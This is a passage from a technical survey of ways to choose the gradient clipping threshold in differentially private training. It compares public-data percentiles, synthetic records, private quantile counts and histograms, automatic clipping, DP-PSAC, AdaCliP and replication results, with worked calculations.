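The percentile rule needs labelled records, because a gradient depends on how wrong the prediction is. Images without diagnoses are often easier to get than images with them. The labels may not matter at the start of training. In two-class logistic regression with all weights at zero, for example, every prediction is 0.5 and every gradient has length ‖x‖/2, whatever the label.

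Later, the trainer could use the model's predictions to estimate the missing labels. If the model gives a record a probability p of being positive, the gradient has length (1 − p)‖x‖ if the label is positive and p‖x‖ if it is negative. The trainer could draw a label for each record with these probabilities to get a list of plausible lengths. This is only a suggestion, and it fails if the model is overconfident. Suppose features have length 1 and the model assigns 95% probability to each label it predicts. About 95% of the estimated gradient lengths are then 0.05, so the estimated 90th percentile is also 0.05. If the model is wrong on 20% of records, the true 90th percentile is 0.95, 19 times as large.

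In some applications, the private records have public features. Cummings and colleagues give the example of online advertising, where whether a user saw an advertisement may count as public, while whether they made a purchase is private. If the privacy guarantee covers only the labels, the trainer can calculate the gradient length of every private record under each of the two possible labels. The features then have no distribution shift, but the trainer still has to estimate how often the model is wrong.

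*An Adaptive Technique for Neural Network Training with Private Features* (Monir, Fauzan and colleagues, 2026) studies the opposite case, in which the labels are public and the features are private. Users of a shopping site may rate products openly but want to hide their age and income. In a clinical study, treatment outcomes may be public while patients' genetic profiles are private. Public labels are much less useful for clipping, because a gradient can't be computed from a label without its features.

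Monir and colleagues add noise to the outputs of a layer inside the network instead of to the gradients. They clip each output separately and adjust the threshold using information from earlier rounds, not the labels. Public labels could still help a trainer who has a few complete records from elsewhere, because they give the exact share of each class in the private data, which the weighted percentile needs.

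### Synthetic records

If no real public records are available, the trainer can generate synthetic ones. Nasr and colleagues generated images for DOPE-SGD, but their generator needed up to 2,000 real public images. *Do You Really Need Public Data?* tests a method that needs no real records. A large language model receives only a description of the table, with the name, meaning and permitted values of each column. It either writes records directly or builds a model of how the columns influence one another, from which a program draws records. The method doesn't use the private records, so it uses no privacy budget as long as the description is public.

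On the Spanish disability survey at ε = 1, a warm start on records generated by the better language models raised the AUC by 0.17, nearly as much as the 0.19 from the real 2020 survey. Neither real nor synthetic public data helped with a larger private dataset of 23,006 census records, but both helped when the researchers kept only 5% of those records.

Another test used public data only to choose settings for programs that generate private synthetic data. Even records with random relationships between the columns sometimes worked. For one generator on the census data, no other public dataset led to clearly better settings. The same records were almost useless for a warm start. The researchers suggest that good settings may depend more on the table's format and the generator than on the private data. These results support the idea that public data can be less similar to the private data when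 used to choose a setting than when used to train a model, although the researchers did not try to choose a clipping threshold this way.

A threshold may be harder to choose than those settings because it depends on how predictable the labels are. Language models may write stereotypical records whose labels are very easy to predict from the other columns. The gradients would then be too small, as they are for public records the model has already fitted, and C would be set too low. Comparing the datasets beforehand might not reveal the problem, since two standard measures of similarity did not predict which public data would be useful in these tests.

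The objection to web data also applies to synthetic records, since language models learn from scraped text and can repeat parts of it. The researchers acknowledge this and recommend testing how much of a dataset the model has memorised. They chose two surveys whose private editions appeared in April 2024, after some of the models' training data ended. A hospital's unpublished records are unlikely to be in a language model's training data, but the synthetic patients could still resemble real people whose details are on the web.

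## Setting the threshold without public data

A trainer without suitable public records can measure the lengths of the private gradients and add noise to the measurement. This uses some privacy budget, but usually too little to be a strong reason to prefer public data. Other methods never measure gradient lengths, and either give nearly all gradients the same length or adjust the clipping using the noisy results of earlier steps.

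### A noisy average of gradient lengths

Van der Veen and colleagues set each layer's threshold to a constant α times the average gradient length in the previous batch. One very long gradient could shift this average by any amount, so they cap every length at twice the previous threshold and add noise in proportion to the cap. The first step has no previous batch, so they first train the model for one step on images of random noise, which contain no private information, and start from the average gradient length on those images.

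On CIFAR-10 at ε = 20, this raised a small network's accuracy to 63.5%, from 61.6% with the best fixed threshold found by grid search. The gain could be partly luck. Bao and Bindschaedler trained another CIFAR-10 network 500 times at ε = 8, changing only the random numbers. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.9 points, and the best and worst runs were 4.5 points apart.

The trainer still has to choose α, the cap and the noise on the lengths. Doubling the cap or the noise hardly changed accuracy, and an α of 1 was close to the best value on three image datasets. Even an accurately measured average length can be a poor threshold, as the earlier example with 200 long gradients showed.

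### Counting gradients below the threshold

Andrew and colleagues count how many gradients are no longer than C, which requires no cap because one record changes the count by at most 1. They clip whole-user updates, but the rule works equally well for per-example gradients:

C_{t+1} = C_t · exp(−η_C · (b − p)).

Here b is a noisy estimate of the share of gradients whose norm is at most C_t, p is the target share, and η_C controls how fast C_t adjusts. The recommended values are p = 0.5, which targets the median norm, and η_C = 0.2.

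The rule comes from a loss function that is smallest when C is the desired quantile. For a gradient of length x, the loss is (1 − p)(C − x) if x is at most C, and p(x − C) otherwise. Averaged over a batch, its slope in C is the share of gradients no longer than C, minus p. The rule therefore moves C in the direction that reduces the average loss. The exponential keeps C positive and lets it change by orders of magnitude.

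Suppose a batch has 100 gradients, C is 2, and 80 gradients are no longer than C. The recommended noise on the count has a standard deviation of one twentieth of the batch size, here 5. If the noise happens to add 3, b is 0.83 and the new threshold is

2 · exp(−0.2 · 0.33) = 1.87.

Without noise it would be 1.88. Even an error of 15 gradients, three standard deviations, would change C by only 3%.

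C can be slow to reach the right value. With p = 0.5, it rises by at most about 10% per step, so a tenfold increase takes 23 steps. Andrew and colleagues start at C = 0.1 because too high a start would add a lot of noise before C could fall. With p = 0.9, C falls by at most 2% per step, so it could fall by no more than 43% in the roughly 28 steps that AdaMix trains for at ε = 1. A threshold set at a percentile of public gradient lengths adjusts immediately at every step. A larger η_C would speed up the private rule but make C more sensitive to noise in the count.

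### How much budget the count uses

The gradients and the count come from the same batch, so the privacy analysis has to treat them as one release. Let σ_g be the noise multiplier for the gradients and σ_b the standard deviation of the noise on the count. Relative to its noise, a record's clipped gradient has length at most 1/σ_g. Andrew and colleagues record each gradient as +½ or −½ instead of 1 or 0, so its contribution to the count is 1/(2σ_b). The combined length is

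√(1/σ_g² + 1/(2σ_b)²).

To keep the guarantee of ordinary DP-SGD with noise multiplier σ, this must equal 1/σ. The gradients therefore need

σ_g = 1/√(1/σ² − 1/(2σ_b)²).

For σ = 1 and batches of 100, σ_b is 5 and σ_g is 1/√0.99, or 1.005, so the main noise rises by 0.5%. The table applies the formula to other cases, with σ_b always set to a twentieth of the batch size.

| Case | Batch size | σ | Noise on the count | Increase in main noise |
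|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very small batch | 20 | 1 | 1 | 15% |
| dp-GAN's settings on MNIST | 64 | 1.086 | 3.2 | 1.5% |
| Example above | 100 | 1 | 5 | 0.5% |
| Larger batch | 1,000 | 1 | 50 | 0.005% |
| AdaMix's settings on MIT-67 | 5,000 | 20 | 250 | 0.08% |

AdaMix runs for about 200 steps at ε = 3. Setting the threshold with a private count at every step would use, in total, a third of the privacy budget of one training step, so using public data instead would save only that amount.

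The main noise has to rise substantially only for very small batches, and even then the trainer can limit the increase by accepting a less accurate count. With batches of 20 and σ_b = 5, the main noise rises by 0.5%. The measured share is then typically off by 25 percentage points, but with η_C = 0.2 this error changes C by about 5% per step.

The same formula casts doubt on the accounting of van der Veen and colleagues. They raised the main noise multiplier from 0.7225 to 0.725 to offset the privacy loss from the average length, which had its own noise multiplier of 2.5. Because each record contributes its full capped length, the formula uses σ_b in place of 2σ_b and gives a main multiplier of 0.755. They may have treated the lengths as coming from a separate random batch, the accounting problem described earlier for dp-GAN. If so, their adaptive run had a slightly weaker privacy guarantee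 than the fixed-threshold run it outperformed.

### How well the private median works

Andrew and colleagues tested the private median on six federated tasks with 100 users per round. They compared it with the best of five fixed thresholds, chosen after trying all five.

| Task | Measure | Private median | Best fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Accuracy | 55.1% | 55.1% |
| Handwritten characters, recognition | Accuracy | 85.0% | 84.8% |
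| Handwritten characters, reconstruction | Error (lower is better) | 0.080 | 0.083 |
| Shakespeare, next character | Accuracy | 56.4% | 56.3% |
| Stack Overflow, next word | Accuracy | 24.4% | 24.4% |
| Stack Overflow, tags | Recall | 51.5% | 56.1% |

The median matched the best fixed threshold on every task except tag prediction, which needed much more clipping. The best fixed threshold for tag prediction was 16, the lowest of the five tested. Raising it to the next value, 27.3, reduced recall on the validation data from 55.1% to 51.8%, so a trainer who guessed slightly too high would have lost most of the advantage over the median.

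The noise multipliers in these tests were only 0.01 to 0.1, far too low for a useful guarantee with 100 users per round. Andrew and colleagues argue that a company with a million users could raise the noise multiplier and the number of users per round in proportion, which leaves the noise in the average update unchanged. They estimate that 570 to 8,550 users per round, depending on the task, would be enough for ε = 5 and δ = 10⁻⁹.

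Their method still leaves a use for public data, since they recommend choosing the learning rates on non-private proxy data, with adaptive clipping switched on, before training on the private data. Clipping at a private quantile also causes the bias described earlier and can still be unfair to small groups.

### A private histogram

DC-SGD, a method by Wei and colleagues, measures the whole distribution of gradient lengths. It sorts the lengths in each batch into 20 bins, with any lengths beyond the histogram's range going into the last bin, and adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 to each bin's count. It then uses the noisy histogram to set the threshold for the next step in one of two ways.

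The percentile version, DC-SGD-P, adds up the bins from the left until they contain p% of the gradients and sets C to the middle of the last bin it added. Unlike the rule based on counts, it can move C a long way in one step. The other version, DC-SGD-E, takes the noise into account as well. It tests 20 values between 0.1 and 2 times the current C and selects the one that minimises

σ_g²C²d/B² + average of max(‖g‖ − C, 0)².

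The first term is the squared length of the noise, and the second is the average squared length that clipping removes from a gradient. If the best value is at either end of the range, the search continues from there. The search uses only the noisy histogram, so repeating it uses no more of the privacy budget.

This formula overstates the harm from clipping because it squares each record's error before averaging. The update depends on the error of the average gradient, where records' errors can cancel, and the square of that error is never larger than the formula's average. In the earlier example with 800 short and 200 long gradients, the formula gives C = 4.76, while the best threshold for one step is 4. Using the formula's threshold raises the total error only slightly, from 0.45 to 0.48. If the noise doubles, the best threshold falls to 2.5, but the formula lowers C only to 4.17.

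A histogram uses more of the privacy budget than a count because its noise is usually smaller relative to the batch. With σ = 1 and noise of 5 per bin, the gradient noise has to rise by 2% to compensate. At σ = 3 it would have to rise by 25%, so Wei and colleagues add more noise to the histogram when σ is high.

Wei and colleagues highlight a gain of 10.62 percentage points over DP-SGD on CIFAR-10, with a 34-layer network at ε = 2. The table shows that almost all of this gain comes from avoiding the privacy loss from tuning. In the table, "Tuning counted" means that all the trial runs together had to stay within ε = 2. With a second method of accounting for the trials, the gain was 19.54 points.

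| Method | Combinations tried | Accuracy, tuning counted | Accuracy, tuning ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 10 | 33.30% | 43.72% |
| Private count | 45 | 25.73% | 44.15% |
| DC-SGD-P | 9 | 33.75% | 43.66% |
| DC-SGD-E | 1 | 43.92% | 44.07% |

When tuning uses none of the privacy budget, DC-SGD-E is only 0.35 points better than the best fixed threshold, which is less than the standard deviation of its runs. The comparison also puts the private count at a disadvantage, because Wei and colleagues tuned both its target share and its speed. Andrew and colleagues recommend default values for both, and using them would have required only one run.

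DC-SGD-P is harder to use without tuning because its accuracy depended strongly on p, and the best p varied between datasets. Harder tasks seemed to need a lower p. DC-SGD-E has no such setting, but on MNIST it did slightly worse than a tuned fixed threshold when the privacy loss from tuning was not counted.

Tuning C on private records can use a large share of the privacy budget. A threshold set from public data avoids this tuning, but so does a private estimate with good default settings.

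### Automatic clipping

A trainer can also avoid estimating lengths by making nearly all gradients equally long. Bu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Clipping*, replace each gradient g with

g / (‖g‖ + r), where r = 0.01 by default.

The result is always shorter than 1, so the noise has standard deviation σ in each entry and there is no C to set. As with very low thresholds, multiplying the gradients and the noise by C would only rescale the learning rate in SGD and cancel out in Adam.

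Bu and colleagues observed that the best private models often used very low thresholds. In one set of experiments with GPT-2, clipping shortened every gradient at every step. On ImageNet, doubling the best threshold cut accuracy from 45% to 31%, and quadrupling it cut accuracy to 0.1%. Automatic clipping leaves only the learning rate to tune, so tuning took a fifth as many runs in their experiments.

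The method still contains a threshold, though, as rewriting the formula shows:

g / (‖g‖ + r) = (1/r) · [g · r/(‖g‖ + r)].

The vector in square brackets is always shorter than r, and it is almost equal to g when g is much shorter than r. It is therefore a smooth version of ordinary clipping at C = r, and the factor 1/r only rescales the learning rate. The default setting amounts to smooth clipping at 0.01. This works well if the gradients are much longer than 0.01 and training does not require the information in their lengths.

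Differences in gradient length sometimes matter for training. In the earlier example with 800 short and 200 long gradients, automatic clipping makes all 1,000 almost equally long. Their average becomes +0.58, although the true average is −0.6. The noise has length 0.1, which is too small to reverse the sign, so the model moves in the wrong direction.

Bu and colleagues prove that the true gradient still shrinks to zero at the same rate as in ordinary SGD, but they assume that gradients are symmetric around their mean. The gradients in the example are not, since 80% lie 1.1 above the mean and 20% lie 4.4 below it. The proof also requires the constant r to be positive. With r = 0, gradients can cancel and stall training, as described earlier for low thresholds.

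In eight comparisons on image tasks, automatic clipping was 0.06 to 0.42 percentage points more accurate than ordinary clipping. Bu and colleagues consider percentile methods somewhat ad hoc because these methods replace the clipping threshold C with other settings, such as the percentile and the share of the privacy budget used to measure it.

### The weight of short gradients

*Differentially Private Learning with Per-Sample Adaptive Clipping* objects that normalisation gives short gradients too much weight. As its measurements showed, short gradients rarely point the same way as the batch average, so enlarging them turns the update away from the true gradient. Its own method, DP-PSAC, multiplies each gradient by

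1 / (‖g‖ + r/(‖g‖ + r)).

The table compares the weights for r = 0.1 with those of ordinary clipping at C = 1.

| Gradient length | Automatic clipping | DP-PSAC | Ordinary clipping, C = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

DP-PSAC brings the weights of the shortest gradients back to about 1, and the result is close to ordinary clipping at C = 1, so it also assumes a scale for the gradients. If every gradient in a model had length 0.005, DP-PSAC would leave them almost unchanged while adding noise suited to gradients of length 1. In the example with 800 short gradients, the average is still +0.40, because a length of 0.5 is not short on this scale.

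In tests on Fashion MNIST, DP-PSAC's average gradient was close to the true direction more often than automatic clipping's was. DP-PSAC's convergence proof does not assume symmetric gradients, but it leaves an error that more training cannot remove. Over seven image tasks, DP-PSAC's accuracy was only 0.06 to 0.56 percentage points higher than automatic clipping's and 0.11 to 0.34 points higher than ordinary clipping's.

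### AdaCliP: learning from earlier noisy gradients

AdaCliP, Pichapati and colleagues' method, subtracts an estimated mean from each entry of a gradient and divides each entry by its own scale. It clips the resulting vector to length 1, adds noise, then reverses the scaling and adds the mean back. The estimates come from the noisy gradients of earlier steps, so they use no extra privacy budget.

If entry j typically differs from its mean by s_j, the scales that minimise the total squared noise are

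b_j = √(s_j · (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_d)).

For four entries with typical deviations of 3, 4, 0.3 and 0.4, the scales are 4.8, 5.5, 1.5 and 1.8. With σ = 1, these are the sizes of the noise in the original units. The squared noise adds up to 59, compared with 101 for a single threshold or AdaDPS.

This calculation assumes that the trainer knows the deviations, which are hard to estimate in a large model. Suppose a model has a million parameters and is trained with batches of 1,000 records, σ = 1 and a single threshold equal to the length of the gradients. The noise in each entry of the average gradient is then as large as a typical entry would be if all the gradients agreed. Most real gradients partly cancel, so the signal is weaker than the noise.

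AdaCliP subtracts the known variance of the noise from its estimates and keeps them between two limits that the trainer must choose. Andrew and colleagues describe one of AdaCliP's settings as difficult to tune. AdaDPS avoids noisy estimates by taking its scales from public gradients. Public data could be much more useful for AdaCliP than for setting a single threshold, because a trainer would need to estimate a million numbers instead of one.

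### Adjusting the threshold from the model's weights

In *When Gradient Clipping Becomes a Control Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, Partohaghighi, Marcia and colleagues (2026) set the clipping threshold using only the model's current weights. These weights are already the output of noisy steps, so reading them uses no privacy budget.

Every 10 to 100 steps, their method takes one layer's weight matrix and computes its squared singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches vectors in different directions. It fits a curve proportional to λ^(−ζ) to the distribution of the largest values λ. Earlier research suggests that the exponent ζ is related to how well a network has trained. The method averages ζ over time and multiplies C by

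exp(κ · (ζ − 4)/2),

where κ sets the strength of the adjustment and the fraction cannot go below −1 or above 1. For example, if κ = 0.1 and ζ = 5, C rises by about 5%.

However, a trainer cannot determine the right size of C from the weights. If the trainer multiplies the loss by 100, every gradient becomes 100 times longer, and so the right threshold is 100 times larger. But if the trainer also multiplies C by 100 and divides the learning rate by 100, every update stays the same, and so do the weights and ζ. The method therefore needs a good starting threshold from another source, which it can then adjust.

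Partohaghighi and colleagues acknowledge that ζ is an indirect, empirical signal and that the result depends on the choice of layer. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, C started near 1 and ended at 2.30 with the first layer but at 1.27 with the last. The trainer also has to choose the target for ζ, the strength and frequency of the adjustments, the amount of averaging and any limits on C.

They compared the method with automatic clipping, DP-PSAC and two other adaptive methods on CIFAR-10 at ε of about 8, using training sets with four levels of inequality between classes. At the lowest level, it reached 59.57% accuracy and the others 59.23% to 59.49%, a lead of less than its standard deviation of 0.59 points. At one of the levels, two of the other methods scored higher. These results do not show a clear advantage over methods that use information from the gradients.

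### Do the improvements hold up?

Many of the differences above are smaller than one percentage point, so random variation matters. Bao and Bindschaedler examined this problem in a replication study. Except in the tests on pretrained models, they used ε = 8, batches of 4,096, C = 1 and 200 passes through the data, with three runs per setting. They compared matched runs with a paired t-test and also measured each difference relative to the spread of the runs.

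They found no significant difference between automatic and ordinary clipping:

| Dataset | Ordinary clipping | Automatic clipping | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.15% | 98.14% | 0.71 |
| Fashion MNIST | 86.65% | 86.72% | 0.75 |

Three runs are too few to rule out a small advantage. By the researchers' own rule of thumb, reliably detecting a difference as small as the one on Fashion MNIST would take about 360 runs. An advantage that small would hardly matter in practice, and the researchers agree that automatic clipping achieves its main aim of leaving fewer settings to tune.

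They also tested mixed ghost clipping, which saves memory by clipping without storing every per-example gradient. It had been reported to reach record accuracy with pretrained models, but the original experiments had not separated the effect of clipping from that of the pretrained models. In the replication, it made no significant difference to one pretrained model and reduced the accuracy of another from 97.34% to 95.05%.

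Bao and Bindschaedler simulated how selecting the best runs can create a false improvement. They compared the best three of ten runs of a method with three random runs of the same method. When they counted any gap larger than the two standard deviations combined as an improvement, they found a false improvement in 36% to 40% of trials with privacy. With the t-test, they found one in 15% to 19% of trials.

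### Public against private estimates

A fair test of public data would change only the source of C_t and keep ε and the rest of the training the same. Wei and colleagues discuss AdaMix but do not test it. Bao and Bindschaedler survey both public and private percentiles, but neither is among the 11 techniques they test. Golatkar and colleagues compare AdaMix's public percentile with fixed settings.

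Zhou and colleagues' search on public data did far better on MNIST than two methods that tracked a quantile of the observed gradient lengths. But the search also took the noise into account and lowered the clipping threshold C on a fixed schedule, so we cannot attribute the gap to the public data alone.

AdaMix would be a good basis for a cleaner comparison of public and private thresholds. The trainer could keep its warm start and public gradients but take the 90th percentile of gradient lengths from a private histogram. With 5,000 private images and noise of 250 per bin, the noise added to the gradients would rise by only 0.3%. The histogram would also include gradient lengths from images that the classifier had not yet learned, which are missing from the public data after the warm start. Because the increase in noise is so small, the result would depend almost entirely on which source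 gave the better threshold.
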